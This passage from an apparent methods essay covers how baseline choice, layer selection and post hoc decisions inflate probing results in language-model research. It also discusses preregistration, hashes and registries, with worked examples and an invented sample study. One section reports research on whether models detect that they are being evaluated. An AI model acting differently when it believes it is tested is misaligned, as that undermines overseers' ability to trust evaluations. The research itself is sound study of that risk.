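| Best of 12 layers, a baseline fixed in advance | 82.9 | 80.0 | 2.9 |
| **Best of 12 layers, weakest of 5 baselines** | **82.9** | **77.9** | **5.0** |
| Best of 12 layers, strongest of 5 baselines | 82.9 | 82.1 | 0.8 |

Picking the best layer raises the probe's score by about 2.9 points and picking the weakest baseline lowers the baseline score by about 2.1, which creates a five-point gap where there is no difference. Few researchers would deliberately report their weakest baseline, but someone who tries baselines one at a time and stops at the first that the probe clearly beats can end up reporting one nearly as weak.

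A reader who sees only the two published scores would calculate a standard error of 2.5 points for their difference, which puts the 5.0-point gap right at the usual threshold for significance. Statisticians call the inflation of a selected score the winner's curse. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) studies it in benchmark comparisons between tuned and default language-model systems.

The five-point gap applies only if all the scores are independent. In practice they are correlated, because they come from the same items and items that are hard for one predictor tend to be hard for the others. If every pair of scores has correlation ρ, the gap is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). For example, if two predictors are each 80 percent accurate and are both right on 72 percent of the items, their correlation is 0.5 and the gap is 3.5 points. At a correlation of 0.9, the gap is 1.6 points.

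Correlation between the two predictors shrinks the spurious gap but doesn't make it look less significant. In a test that compares the predictors item by item, the standard error shrinks by the same factor, so the average spurious gap stays at the significance threshold.

In real models, neighbouring layers are more correlated than distant ones. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* estimates 4.0 to 44.5 effectively independent layers for one published set of 15 models. If the 12 layers here behaved like four independent ones, picking the best would add 1.8 points instead of 2.9.

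The gap is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of test items. With 10,000 items, as in the tense experiment, it would be 1.1 points even if the scores were independent. Choosing the layer using other data, as Bollepally and colleagues did, completely removes the probe's share of the inflation but doesn't address the choice of baseline.

### Selectivity after it has guided the choice

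Choices made after seeing the results can affect careful papers too. Hewitt and Liang disclose that they tried 20 alternatives to their default probe settings, hand-picked one per probe with the help of selectivity, and reported their results on the development set. For the part-of-speech probe with one hidden layer, the choice raised selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6.

A rise of 12 points is much too large to be due to chance across 20 settings on a corpus of this size, so the improvement is real. But selectivity is no longer an independent check on that probe, because the researcher searched for settings that made it high, and its exact value is probably slightly inflated. The researcher can easily correct this by drawing new random labels for the control task once the settings are final, retraining the probe and scoring it on the test set, which has not been used yet.

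It is also hard for readers to reconstruct how settings were hand-picked. Hewitt and Liang write that the right choice of probe gave considerably higher selectivity than dropout "in all cases", but for the bilinear probe on dependency edges, selectivity is 7.9 with the hand-picked setting and 16.7 with dropout. They also wanted accuracy, and the hand-picked probe is 0.6 points more accurate, but they state no rule for weighing accuracy against selectivity. For the tagging probes with hidden layers, they report the chosen size as 45 units in the main text and 10 in a table caption.

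The choice doesn't affect their comparison of ELMo's layers, for which they used the default settings throughout.

### Baselines that nobody tunes

Researchers have more reason to improve their own method than the baseline it has to beat. *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines* (2019) compares two standard tests for systems that recommend films. Published baselines were misleadingly weak for years on one, MovieLens 10M, but well calibrated on the other, the Netflix Prize. The paper's explanation is that contestants could climb the prize leaderboard by tuning known methods, whereas researchers who get a good result from an old method have trouble publishing it.

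*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes a similar case from metric learning, where networks learn to place similar images close together. Published scores rose steadily, but when researchers tuned the old and new methods equally well, the original method did about as well as the newer ones.

Ritzert (2026), in *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, used language models to extract 27,723 results from 885 peer-reviewed papers on learning from graphs. In 67.1 percent of the papers he analysed, at least one result was significantly worse than a value that another paper had already published for the same method. In 38.5 percent of cases, the better value would have at least halved the method's distance to the best result on that dataset.

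The 67.1 percent figure probably overstates how common under-tuning is. The papers contain about 31 results each, so one weak result is easy to find, and Ritzert didn't correct for the number of tests. He also compares each result with the best published value, which can be inflated in the same way as the score from the best of 12 layers. He warns that the extraction may have merged results from incompatible experiments. Rates were lower for a group of datasets with a maintained leaderboard, which suggests that being able to look up a good baseline helps.

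Researchers usually build a new text baseline for each probing study. *REFORMS* (2023), a reporting standard for science that uses machine learning, warns that a baseline may be weak if researchers didn't select it by the same method as their own model. In a probing study, this means trying as many settings for the word-count classifier as for the probe.

A baseline can also be weak by accident. In the submitted version of *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026), a probe on averaged activations scored near chance, and the authors later traced this to rounding. The probe computed two scores in the thousands that differed by about 1, but the number format could only represent steps of 8 or 16 at that size. The authors corrected the results and disclosed the error. Errors like this are easier to miss in a baseline, because most researchers would look for a bug if their main method scored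 at chance.

### EEG gains that disappeared

In 2026 Dani and Liebe reported a low-compute way to improve BIOT and CBraMod, two networks pretrained on EEG recordings of the brain's electrical activity. They briefly continued training the last block of each network on unlabelled recordings from the target dataset, then trained a linear probe to detect seizures. Compared with a probe on the unadapted network, this raised the AUC (times 100) by 36.2 points for BIOT and 29.5 for CBraMod.

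Johny and Sankoorikal (2026), in *Large Reported CHB-MIT Adaptation Gains Disappear with Pretrained Encoders and Matched Probes*, ran the released code and wrote their own version of it. They found two problems:

- Unless the user set an option that appears in none of the supplied configuration files, the code adapted a network with random weights, while the baseline probe read the pretrained one.
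- The CBraMod probe read a layer meant for reconstructing the input signal, with dropout still switched on.

| Comparison | Gain for BIOT | Gain for CBraMod |
|---|---|---|
| As published | +36.2 | +29.5 |
| Adaptation starts from pretrained weights | +0.5 | +8.7 |
| The same, with the probe on the encoder's output and dropout off | −0.6 | +0.01 |

Starting from the right weights was enough to remove the gain for BIOT, but for CBraMod the probe mattered as well. With the corrected probe, the unadapted CBraMod scored 92.0, compared with the 83.7 that Dani and Liebe had reported for the adapted network. An untrained baseline would have revealed the problem early, because on this dataset's two test patients a probe on BIOT with random weights scored 90.1, while a probe on the pretrained network scored 55.0.

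The random start looks like a programming error, not a choice made after seeing results. How long to train the probe is a choice, and it also affected the results. On a second dataset, adapting BIOT seemed to add 9.2 points when every probe followed one fixed training recipe. When Johny and Sankoorikal gave the probes on the adapted and unadapted networks the same search over 30 settings, the gain fell to 1.7 points. The fixed recipe had left the baseline badly undertrained, and the search raised its score from 51.3 to 73.6. Two apparent gains of about 21 points from longer adaptation shrank to 2.4 and 3.1.

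Of 18 comparisons with tuned probes, 12 support an effect of adaptation within three points of zero and six are inconclusive, so their results don't show that adaptation is useless. None of the configurations they tried reproduced the whole published table, so they can't confirm which settings Dani and Liebe used. They acknowledge choosing the corrected probe after seeing results. That choice is easier to defend than most, because for this dataset CBraMod's developers read the network in the same place as the corrected probe.

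### Thirty-six prompts and a trend in both directions

*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, by Valentin Noël, examines a choice that papers seldom recognize as a choice. Several groups have tried to measure whether language models can detect that they are being tested. They average a model's activations over prompts that announce an evaluation, subtract the average over prompts that suggest ordinary use, and score how well the resulting direction separates new examples. Two published studies reached different conclusions about whether the score rises or falls with model size.

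Noël wrote six evaluation prompts and six ordinary-use prompts, combined them into 36 pairs around identical task text, and repeated the measurement on four Qwen2.5 models. The table gives three of the pairs, all with the same evaluation prompt. The score is the AUC's largest distance from 0.5 at any layer.

| Ordinary-use prompt | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
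| An agent midway through a task | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A request from an application | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

The correlations for all 36 pairs ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, and both published values fall inside that range. Of the 36, 21 were positive and 15 were negative, so a researcher who tried a few prompts could have reported either trend.

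Noise probably doesn't explain all of this variation, even though correlations over four models are very unstable. When Noël split the test items in half and fitted the trends separately, the 36 slopes from one half correlated with those from the other at 0.78, so each prompt pair has a fairly stable trend on these models. Two other model families also gave both positive and negative trends, although up to 83 percent of the pairs agreed on a positive one. However, Noël designed the prompts to differ, so the spread may be larger than researchers would produce by writing prompts naturally.

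Details missing from the published descriptions also affected the scores. Noël tried 12 versions of the procedure that all fit the description but differed in choices such as which layers they searched and whether they dropped whitespace tokens. The version used accounted for 27.5 percent of the variance in the scores, and the model being measured accounted for about a tenth of that or less.

Such details can also determine whether a result beats its control. The code released with one of the two studies has two ways of formatting the prompts, and there is no record of which was used. For the smallest model, the published score of 0.211 is 2.1 standard deviations above a control with permuted labels under one format, and 0.2 standard deviations above it under the other.

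Noël reports making a choice of this kind himself. He had planned to call the sign of a trend reliable if the two halves of the data agreed on it for at least 75 percent of the prompt pairs, but they agreed for 70 percent. He then saw that the halves agreed more often on steeper trends, and changed the rule to 90 percent agreement among the steepest quarter. Under the new rule, the signs counted as reliable. He has since dropped that rule and rests the conclusion on the correlation between the slopes. He writes that the change belongs among the choices his paper is about because it looked defensible.

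## How baselines are frozen before the main experiment

Noël could report changing his threshold because he had written down the original. Researchers can protect a comparison with baselines in the same way, by choosing and recording the baselines and the rule for judging them before looking at the probe's main result. But "freezing a baseline" can mean four different things, and each leaves other choices open.

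### Procedure, predictor, score and decision rule

| What the researcher fixes | Example | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| The baseline's procedure | Counts of words and word pairs, logistic regression, the best of 30 settings in cross-validation | The training data, the random seed and the number of reruns |
| Its trained predictor | The file of weights that this procedure produced | The test items and the margin that counts as a win |
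| Its score | "54.6 percent" | Whether the probe's score comes from the same items |
| The decision rule | "Supported if the probe beats the text baseline by more than two points" | How strong the text baseline is |

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* describes a classifier in enough detail to rebuild it. The classifier counts words and word pairs in each question, ignores those that occur in only one question or in more than 95 percent of questions, and fits a logistic regression with stated settings. Following the same procedure with different training questions will still produce a different classifier.

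Fixing the trained predictor leaves researchers fewer choices to adjust. Tsatsos trained each probe and each text classifier once, on all 450 XSTest prompts, and then scored them on OR-Bench. *The Entanglement Wall* also kept the probes' layers and thresholds fixed when testing on new requests, along with the thresholds of two text classifiers, and retrained neither the probes nor the classifiers, so neither could benefit from fitting to those requests.

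A useful record includes at least the trained baseline predictors and the decision rule. A researcher who promises only to beat "a text baseline" by two points can still pick an easy baseline, and one who fixes the baseline but not the margin can decide afterwards that half a point is enough. Recording the training procedure also helps, because it shows how hard the researcher tuned the baseline.

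### Why a development score makes a poor bar

A baseline's score on development data can be the wrong threshold for a probe's test score, because the test items may be easier or harder and a small development set gives a noisy score. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) compared a probe with a text baseline that got 12 of 77 development pairs right (0.156) and 57 of 293 test pairs (0.195). The sampling error of the development score is about 0.04, so the difference may be chance. If Sion had fixed the threshold at 0.156, a probe that scored 0.18 on the test pairs would have passed despite doing worse than the baseline on the same pairs.

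Choosing a probe's layer and settings by cross-validation biases its cross-validation score upward. Bollepally and colleagues' best emotion probe scored 65.6 percent in the cross-validation they used for this choice and 63.6 percent on the held-out descriptions. Comparing the higher score with the word-count score of 54.6 percent would have given a margin of 11 points instead of 9.

Researchers should freeze the trained baseline before the main experiment and score it on the locked test set together with the probe. This makes the comparison more precise because they can compare the two item by item. They can safely write down a baseline's score in advance only if it follows from the design and their reasoning is right. One example is the AUC of exactly 0.5 for frames alone in Ben-Ami and colleagues' paired videos.

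### The order of work

1. Run every baseline on the development data before running the main experiment. Text baselines need no activations, so this costs little.
2. If a baseline solves the task, change the task and run the baselines again.
3. Choose the settings for the probe and the baselines with equal effort, then train and save the final versions.
4. Write down the decision rule, including the baselines that count, the margin over each, and the results that would be inconclusive.
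5. Calculate how many test items the rule needs.
6. Run the analysis code on simulated data with a known answer, then record the code, the predictors and the list of test items.
7. Open the test set and run the analysis once.
8. Log every change, with its date and what the researcher had seen by then.

Testing the analysis code on simulated data catches programming errors before they can affect the results. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026), a study of how language models combine evidence, provides an example. The researchers ran a pilot on 26 October and settled the plan before collecting any formal data. They tested the analysis code on simulated data, registered the study, and then began the formal runs.

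Researchers should choose a margin they can defend without knowing the result. *The Entanglement Wall* tests whether probes for harmful requests fail on harmless requests about the same topics. Its criteria for failure include a loss of more than 0.10 in AUC and a balanced error rate above 0.20, with confidence bounds above both thresholds. It also defines the opposite verdict and calls anything in between mixed. Three of the five probes met all the criteria for failure, and two were mixed. The margins are round numbers, and the paper presents them as criteria for the study, not as limits for deployment.

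It also helps to check what result the rule would give if nothing worked. Cacioli (2026), in *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction*, tested whether small language models learn from invented words that shape defines categories of objects. The study tested the models' predictions without a probe, but the same check applies to probing. One preregistered rule counted transfer to new sentence patterns as successful if accuracy there was at least 75 percent of the accuracy on familiar patterns. Both accuracies were at chance, so the ratio passed easily, and Cacioli calls the confirmation vacuous. The main rule was better because it required accuracy at least 15 points above chance and 10 points above that of models trained on scrambled text. The models scored 51 to 52 percent, with chance at 50, and clearly failed.

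### How many items a comparison needs

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, found that common probing datasets range from hundreds of examples to more than 100,000. They propose a way to choose the size when comparing two probing set-ups:

1. Run both on a small pilot dataset and record the scores R₁ and R₂.
2. If the scores differ by very little, such as half a point, repeat the pilot with other samples. If they remain indistinguishable, stop, because there may be no difference to find.
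3. Otherwise take half the gap, |R₁ − R₂| / 2. Use a bound from learning theory to find a training set large enough that each score should be within this distance of the best its classifier could reach. The order of the two scores then can't reverse.
4. Add development and test sets in the usual proportions. With a split of 8:1:1, the total is 1.25 times the training set.

They judge the resulting sizes by power, which is the probability that a statistical test detects a difference that exists, and ask for at least 0.8. Their test is McNemar's, which uses only the items that one predictor gets right and the other gets wrong. If p₁₀ is the share that only the probe gets right, p₀₁ the share that only the baseline gets right, and M the number of test items, the statistic is

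χ² = M (p₁₀ − p₀₁)² / (p₁₀ + p₀₁)

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5 percent level. Zhu and colleagues estimated power by repeatedly drawing samples of test items and counting how often the result was significant. In their case studies, the recommended sizes always gave a power above 0.8.

These simulations support the method better than the theory does. The paper's worked example counts the possible linear classifiers with D + 1 weights, each stored in 32 bits, as 2³² × (D + 1). The correct count is (2³²)^(D + 1), and with it the same formula requires about 73 million training examples instead of 40,000. The half-gap rule is therefore a rule of thumb that worked on the tasks tested but isn't guaranteed to work on others.

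Once the predictors are frozen, only the number of test items matters. Suppose the rule is that the 95 percent interval for the gap must be entirely above a margin m. For a true gap d and a power of 0.8, the researcher needs roughly

M = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁₀ + p₀₁ − d²) / (d − m)²

In the invented complaint study, the probe scored 91 percent and word counts scored 86 percent. Suppose the probe alone was right on 12 percent of the messages and word counts alone were right on 7 percent, so the two disagreed on 19 percent.

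| True gap | Margin in the rule | Test messages needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0 points | about 600 |
| 5 points | 2 points | about 1,600 |
| 3 points, with a better text baseline and the same rate of disagreement | 2 points | about 15,000 |

The last row is a good reason to build the strongest baseline before calculating the sample size. If the pilot gap comes from a weak baseline, or from the best of many layers, the calculated sample will be too small. Requiring the probe to beat several baselines increases the required sample size further, because the probe fails if it doesn't beat all of them.

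### A target that always had the lowest reward

*Before the Choice*, a preprint from November 2026, follows most of these steps and documents what happened at each. Sion wanted to know whether a language model about to choose one of two paths holds information about where the other path leads. The prompt describes a small artificial world as a list of rules that connect arbitrary labels. Actions A and B begin separate branches that end in rewards, and the model answers with a single letter. Sion used Gemma-4-31B-it, a Google model, after three other models failed a test of whether they could do the task.

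The probe's original target was the last state on the branch that the model didn't choose. Before recording any activations, Sion checked 300 pilot worlds and found that this state always had the lowest reward printed in the prompt. A predictor could therefore identify it by comparing the rewards, without following any path.

Sion replaced the target with the second state along the unchosen branch, in worlds where each branch has four steps. The same audit showed that a solver with access to the rules could still work backwards from the lowest reward to this state, so the change made the shortcut longer but didn't remove it.

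### Four baselines that the probe had to beat

Sion generated separate development and test sets, each with 4,800 worlds from 300 families of related worlds. On the development set, Sion searched 17 layers and eight combinations of other settings with three random seeds, then froze 16 trained predictors, including the baselines' probes. For each world, the probe had to pick the target from six labels. It scored a point only if it was right for both worlds in a related pair. Guessing independently on each world would score on 1/36 of pairs, or about 0.028.

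The decision rule required at least 180 usable pairs and 100 families, so that a smaller sample would count as insufficient rather than as a failure. The probe then had to beat all four baselines, with the 95 percent interval for each difference entirely above zero. The intervals came from resampling whole families, because worlds in the same family are similar.

The test set supplied 293 pairs from 200 families. The probe got six of them right, a score of 0.020.

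| Baseline | Score | Probe minus baseline (95% interval) | Beaten? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind of probe on the average of the prompt's embeddings | 0.000 | +0.020 (0.007 to 0.038) | Yes |
| Probes trained on permuted targets, best of three | 0.020 | 0.000 (−0.021 to 0.020) | No |
| Seven features of the text plus the model's own choice of A or B | 0.195 | −0.174 (−0.220 to −0.129) | No |
| Probes that identify four other states, followed by a choice between the two left over | 0.020 | +0.001 (−0.016 to 0.020) | No |

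The hypothesis was not supported. In the top row, the probe did slightly worse than guessing but significantly beat a baseline that got no pair right. If the rule had required the probe to beat only that baseline, rather than all four, the study would have counted as a success.

The development scores, 0.030 for the probe and 0.156 for the text baseline, had already suggested this outcome. Sion could have tried another layer or scoring method, but kept the criterion unchanged and ran the test as planned.

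The failure was partly due to the probe, which represented each candidate label by a context-free embedding. Later diagnostics on the development set showed that the probe couldn't reliably identify even labels that the prompt explicitly connected with the chosen action. The result therefore provides little evidence about whether the model represents the other path. A positive control, meaning a property the probe should be able to detect, would have revealed this problem before Sion used up the test set.

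Those diagnostics also showed that one baseline had been frozen in a weak form. When Sion represented the labels by the model's activations at the point where it reads them, the probe's score on development pairs rose to 0.688. But only two states occur at the second step, one on each branch, and a control that identified the chosen branch's state and then picked the other state scored 0.818. The frozen baseline in the table's last row also worked by elimination, but its component probes did poorly on new families and it scored only 0.020.

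For a follow-up, Sion redesigned the worlds to block this kind of elimination and fixed a positive control in advance. The probe had to identify a state on the chosen branch with at least 80 percent accuracy. At first it reached only 40 percent, so Sion classed the result for the unchosen branch as inconclusive. With more training data, it reached 89 percent on new families, but its accuracy on the unchosen branch was 52 percent, not detectably above chance (50 percent). Sion estimated that a new locked test with 600 families would have a power of only about 0.35 to detect a two-point advantage, and decided not to create one.

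### A chance level of 0.25 that could reach 0.50

The follow-up's decision rule also needed correcting. The two worlds in each pair differ in which of two candidate paths leads to a reward on the unchosen branch. Sion planned to count a pair as a success if the probe was right in both worlds, and to compare the success rate with ½ × ½ = 0.25. This assumes that the probe's two guesses are independent, but they may not be.

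| What a probe with no information does | Right in both worlds | Accuracy per world |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the same answer in both worlds | 0 | 0.50 |
| Guesses independently in each world | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Gives opposite answers, in a random order | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In simulations, probes that always gave opposite answers passed the original test every time, although they had no information about which order was correct. Sion therefore switched to accuracy per world, which is 0.50 in every row. The new test takes each family's average difference from 0.50, flips the signs at random many times, and measures how often the flipped data give an overall average at least as high as the real one. In 5,000 simulated datasets for each case, the false positive rate was 2.5 percent with independent guesses and 2.2 percent with opposite answers, close to the intended 2.5 percent.

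Sion archived this amendment before recording any activations for the follow-up, so the probe's results there couldn't have prompted the change. The amendment also doesn't affect the verdict on the 293 pairs, because the rule for that verdict compared the probe with other predictors on the same pairs, not with a theoretical chance level.

The study is a single-author preprint about one model and one kind of artificial task. The protocol required authorisation to open the test set and logged access, but the author acknowledges that someone with administrator rights could still have opened it without permission. This is less worrying because the result was negative, and someone who had looked early would presumably have found a way to report a better one.

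### Failure branches, status tables and late changes

Other protocols from 2026 fix more than the criterion in advance. In *Located but Not Releasable*, Xun (2026) studied a small transformer that tends to answer questions about cause and effect from correlations, even though its activations contain the causal structure. A detector was meant to recognise such cases and trigger a change to the activations. Xun recorded every threshold before collecting the corresponding data, along with the exact sentence to publish for each outcome.

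The detector appeared conservative in calibration. On new data, it triggered for none of the 2,400 answers that needed the change and for about 7 percent of those that didn't, above the limit of 2 percent. Xun published the sentence written in advance for a failure, which fixed the verdict but not the explanation. The first explanation in the log wrongly attributed the failure to the change to the activations, which had never run. Xun found the mistake by reading the records of individual answers and logged the correction.

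Xun then registered an amendment that removed the detector and applied the change to every answer. The measured bias fell from 0.38 to 0.26, still far above the required 0.08, and a clause written in advance ruled out the planned next experiment. The conclusion written in advance for this outcome was that the whole family of linear changes at this place in the network is bounded, but Xun had tested only one way of computing the direction for each input, at two strengths, and one fixed direction for comparison. Writing a conclusion in advance keeps the researcher from adjusting it later, but the conclusion can still claim more than the experiment supports.

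Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, gives the status of every analysis in a long table. The study asks whether language models compute intermediate values in arithmetic or merely carry copies of the inputs. The main categories are:

- preregistered;
- post hoc, but with a rule written down before the result;
- exploratory;
- pilot;
- post hoc without a rule.

The notes beside these labels are at least as informative. In one preregistered study, the effect was 0.118, below the bar of 0.15. The next study was also preregistered, but Merin set its bar at 0.025 after seeing the earlier result, and the word problems passed. In another entry, the frozen code required 90 percent accuracy for an analysis to count, but the threshold in the registration was 50 percent. Merin corrected this after the first run. Researchers should therefore check that the frozen code matches the frozen text.

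Merin also had to replace a test meant to detect whether a value follows the arithmetic operation, because it failed on a case where the model certainly computes the value. Merin designed a new version, set its passing threshold using 420 simulated datasets without any computed value, froze it, and tried it on unseen cases. It passed on two. A third model was too inaccurate for its result to count, and Merin chose a replacement after learning this. In a later check, one of 270 simulated datasets passed when it shouldn't have. A minimum signal size would have excluded that dataset, but Merin hadn't registered one.

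Changes to a plan matter most when they come after the results. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026), a study of seven language models, separates amendments made before data collection from simplifications made while running the study. Before collecting data, the researchers added models and changed the main predictor variable. During the study, they replaced ratings by three experts with automatic scoring. The paper maintains that this leaves the hypothesis and the direction of the test unchanged, but automatic scoring does change what the study measures.

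*When the harness decides success* (2026) lists every departure from its plan next to the dated record that authorised it. The researchers adopted one amendment after seeing how the runs it replaced had ended, and they disclose this in the table. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) departed much further from its plan, which had 3,600 combinations of settings, and covered 800 of them in the main evaluation. Readers can still use such results, but they can't assume that the researchers chose the 800 without regard to how they would turn out.

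### What a hash proves

A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces 64 characters, and changing one letter in the file gives a completely different string. If the hash of a released file matches the one in the paper, it is the same file the authors hashed. Xun and Cacioli used MD5, an older method, but SHA-256 is the better choice because people can deliberately construct two different files with the same MD5 hash.

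A match shows that two files are identical, but not when the authors wrote them. Researchers often store their plans in Git, which saves each version of a set of files as a dated "commit". The date comes from the author's own computer, and the author can change it. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) records one commit per folder, made before the test run for that model and containing a plan, the untouched test data and the chosen layers. This is a good format for a record, but an outsider can confirm the order of events only if someone else saw or copied the commits at the time.

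*What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) reports a plan frozen at 09:16:03 UTC on 26 October 2026, and its analysis stops if any recorded script has changed. This protects well against accidental changes, but the repository is not currently public, so readers cannot yet verify the date.

Even a public commit history can be changed. In September 2026, the researchers rewrote the history for *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* to remove details about their machines, which changed the commit identifiers cited in earlier versions of the paper. They report that the plans are identical byte for byte, and they supply a file that matches the old identifiers to the new ones. There is no reason to doubt this, but a rewrite like this could also have been used to replace a plan.

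| Record | What a reader can check | What the reader must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Hash printed in the paper | The released file is the one the authors hashed | When they hashed it |
| Commit in a private repository | Nothing until the authors release it | The date and the order of events |
| Commit in a public repository | The contents, and the order if someone copied it at the time | That the authors haven't rewritten the history |
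| Registration with an outside registry | The contents and a date the authors didn't set | That they hadn't already run the experiment |

*When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (2026) uses "preregistered" for dated or hashed files on the researchers' own machines, and states that these "document a workflow, not an independent third-party timestamp".

An outside registry such as the Open Science Framework (OSF) supplies that timestamp. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* has an OSF registration, but access is restricted, so most readers can't yet compare the plan with the paper. Researchers who want to keep a plan private can register its hash and release the file later. Readers can then use the hash to check that the file hasn't changed since the registration date.

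Neither can prove that the researchers hadn't seen the results. In *Before the Choice*, recording the test activations took under 18 minutes and cost 75 US cents, and the final evaluation took 30 seconds. Anyone could run an experiment like that privately and register the plan afterwards.

### A sample record

Suppose the researchers who studied complaints want to repeat their comparison with a stronger text baseline. They use the 10,000 messages from the first study as development data. A classifier that counts words and word pairs gets 87 percent of them right, and the probe gets 91 percent. The probe alone is right on 10 percent, and the classifier alone on 6 percent. All the details in this record are invented.

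| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Complaints are easier to detect from layer 20 than from the text |
| Locked test set | 1,800 messages from customers who don't appear in the development data. Two people label them without seeing any predictions |
| Probe | Logistic regression on layer 20, last token. Weights saved |
| Text baselines | Words and word pairs; character sequences; averaged static embeddings. Same training messages and same search over 30 settings as the probe. Weights saved |
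| Positive control | The same procedure must detect whether a message contains a question mark with at least 95 percent accuracy. Otherwise the result is inconclusive |
| Decision rule | Supported if the 95 percent interval for probe minus baseline is entirely above 1 point for each text baseline. Intervals come from resampling customers |
| Sample size | About 1,400 messages for a power of 0.8 against the strongest baseline, plus a reserve because customers write more than once |
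| Sentence if the rule fails | "We did not show that layer 20 makes complaints easier to detect than the text does by more than one point." |
| Files | Analysis code, weights and test messages, with SHA-256 hashes |
| Registration | Plan and hashes registered on OSF on 2 March. Test labels opened on 9 March |
| Amendment 1, 5 March | Removed 12 duplicate messages. No test results seen |
| Amendment 2, 10 March | Added a breakdown by message length. Test results seen, so exploratory |

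On the test set, the probe scores 90.0 percent and the classifier with word pairs scores 87.5, a gap of 2.5 points with an interval from 0.7 to 4.3. The probe is significantly better, but the claim fails because the interval extends below the 1 point that the researchers set as their standard in advance. They publish the sentence they wrote before the experiment, together with the gap and its interval. A reader who thinks any gap above zero is enough can apply that standard instead, knowing that the researchers chose a stricter one before seeing the result.

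## Whether preregistration limits post hoc choices

The researchers in that example published a failure that a slightly lower bar would have turned into a success. People disagree about how reliably preregistration, a time-stamped record of hypotheses, design and analysis made before the results are known, has this effect. The argument for it has four premises:

1. Choices made after seeing the results bias comparisons.
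2. A record made in advance prevents such choices or exposes them.
3. Readers compare the record with the paper.
4. The benefit exceeds the cost.

### The debate in language research

In *Preregistering NLP research*, van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021) searched the main archive of natural language processing (NLP) papers and found only four that mentioned preregistration. Like Gelman and Loken, they are concerned about choices that depend on the data. They argue that writing the plan down first separates confirmatory research, which tests a hypothesis, from exploratory research, which looks for patterns worth testing later and doesn't need to be preregistered. Researchers may still depart from the plan if they report what they changed and why.

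They propose a short list of questions for papers that analyse models or run experiments. The right-hand column shows these questions applied to the invented complaint study.

| Question | Complaint study |
|---|---|
| What are the hypotheses or key assumptions? | Layer 20 makes complaints easier to detect than the text does |
| What is the independent variable? | What the classifier sees: activations or text |
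| What is the dependent variable, and how will you measure it? | Accuracy on the test messages |
| Is there one condition (corpus or task), or more? | One company's messages |
| What parameter settings will you use? | Layer, token position, weight decay |
| What data will you use, why, and how will you split it? | Messages from new customers as the test set |
| How will you analyse the results and test the hypotheses? | Interval for probe minus baseline, against a margin of one point |

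The list has no question about baselines, so a researcher could answer every question on it and still choose the text baseline after seeing the probe's score.

Van Miltenburg and colleagues prefer registered reports, in which researchers submit their plan to a journal before running the study. Reviewers assess the plan, and the journal promises to publish the results whatever they are, provided the researchers follow it. Negative results then have the same chance of publication as positive ones, and reviewers can catch a design flaw before anyone uses computing time on the study. In 2021, van Miltenburg and colleagues knew of no NLP journal that offered registered reports. Parapsychologists tried something similar in the 1970s, and *Study preregistration* (Wiseman and Watt, 2026) cites research showing that those early reports contained fewer significant results than ordinary articles.

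Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023), in *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*, replied with a dialogue between two invented philosophers. They raise seven worries about preregistration:

- Researchers can see their results, find a matching hypothesis in older literature and present it as the one they started from.
- It may bias the field toward confirmatory research.
- It has to let researchers reclassify a study as exploratory.
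- It may increase publication bias.
- It may increase flag-planting, which means rushing to claim an idea.
- It may increase p-hacking, which means adjusting an analysis until the result is significant.
- It may make researchers less willing to take risks.

They support these worries with examples and arguments but no measurements. They also assume reviewers assess every registration, as in a registered report. Anyone can file an ordinary preregistration on a website without review, so some of the worries apply to it only weakly.

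### Do later choices bias comparisons?

*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) describes how much the choice of outcome can matter when researchers predict reposts of a social media post from information about its author. A model that predicts whether a post will get at least 10 reposts can be nearly 100 percent accurate. A model with the same data and specification that predicts the number of reposts has an R² of about 0.35. A researcher who tried both could publish the classifier as a success and discard the other model. Few posts reach 10 reposts, so comparing the classifier with the majority-class score would also have revealed the problem, even without preregistration.

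Søgaard and colleagues object that changing a hypothesis after seeing the results is sometimes useful. In their example, Ann and Bob both expect one training technique to beat three others, but both find that a different technique wins on three datasets. Ann publishes the winning technique and implies that she had expected it to win. Bob keeps adding datasets until his favourite comes out ahead. If strict rules prevent researchers from doing what Ann did, more of them may add datasets until they get the result they wanted.

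The other philosopher in the dialogue replies that Ann can call her work exploratory, and Søgaard and colleagues agree that any scheme should allow this. The example therefore supports honest labelling but does not refute the premise. Ann's result is also biased, though less than Bob's, because she chose the best of four techniques using the same data on which she reported its score.

### Does a record prevent or expose them?

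Preregistration can't do much to limit post hoc choices if the researcher already knows the results. Søgaard and colleagues imagine Hippocrates examining ten soldiers with brain injuries, then dropping the hypothesis that fails and registering the one that fits. Van Miltenburg and colleagues concede that nobody can stop people from registering a finished study or several versions of a plan, but argue that more transparency makes fraud harder.

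Registering a study before data collection would prevent researchers from fitting hypotheses to data they have already seen, but then each dataset could support only one registered study, and few NLP papers introduce new data. Van Miltenburg and colleagues argue that researchers may know the dataset as long as they haven't seen the system's outputs or scores. This standard is reasonable for a new system but weaker for a popular benchmark, where other people's published scores already suggest which hypotheses will succeed.

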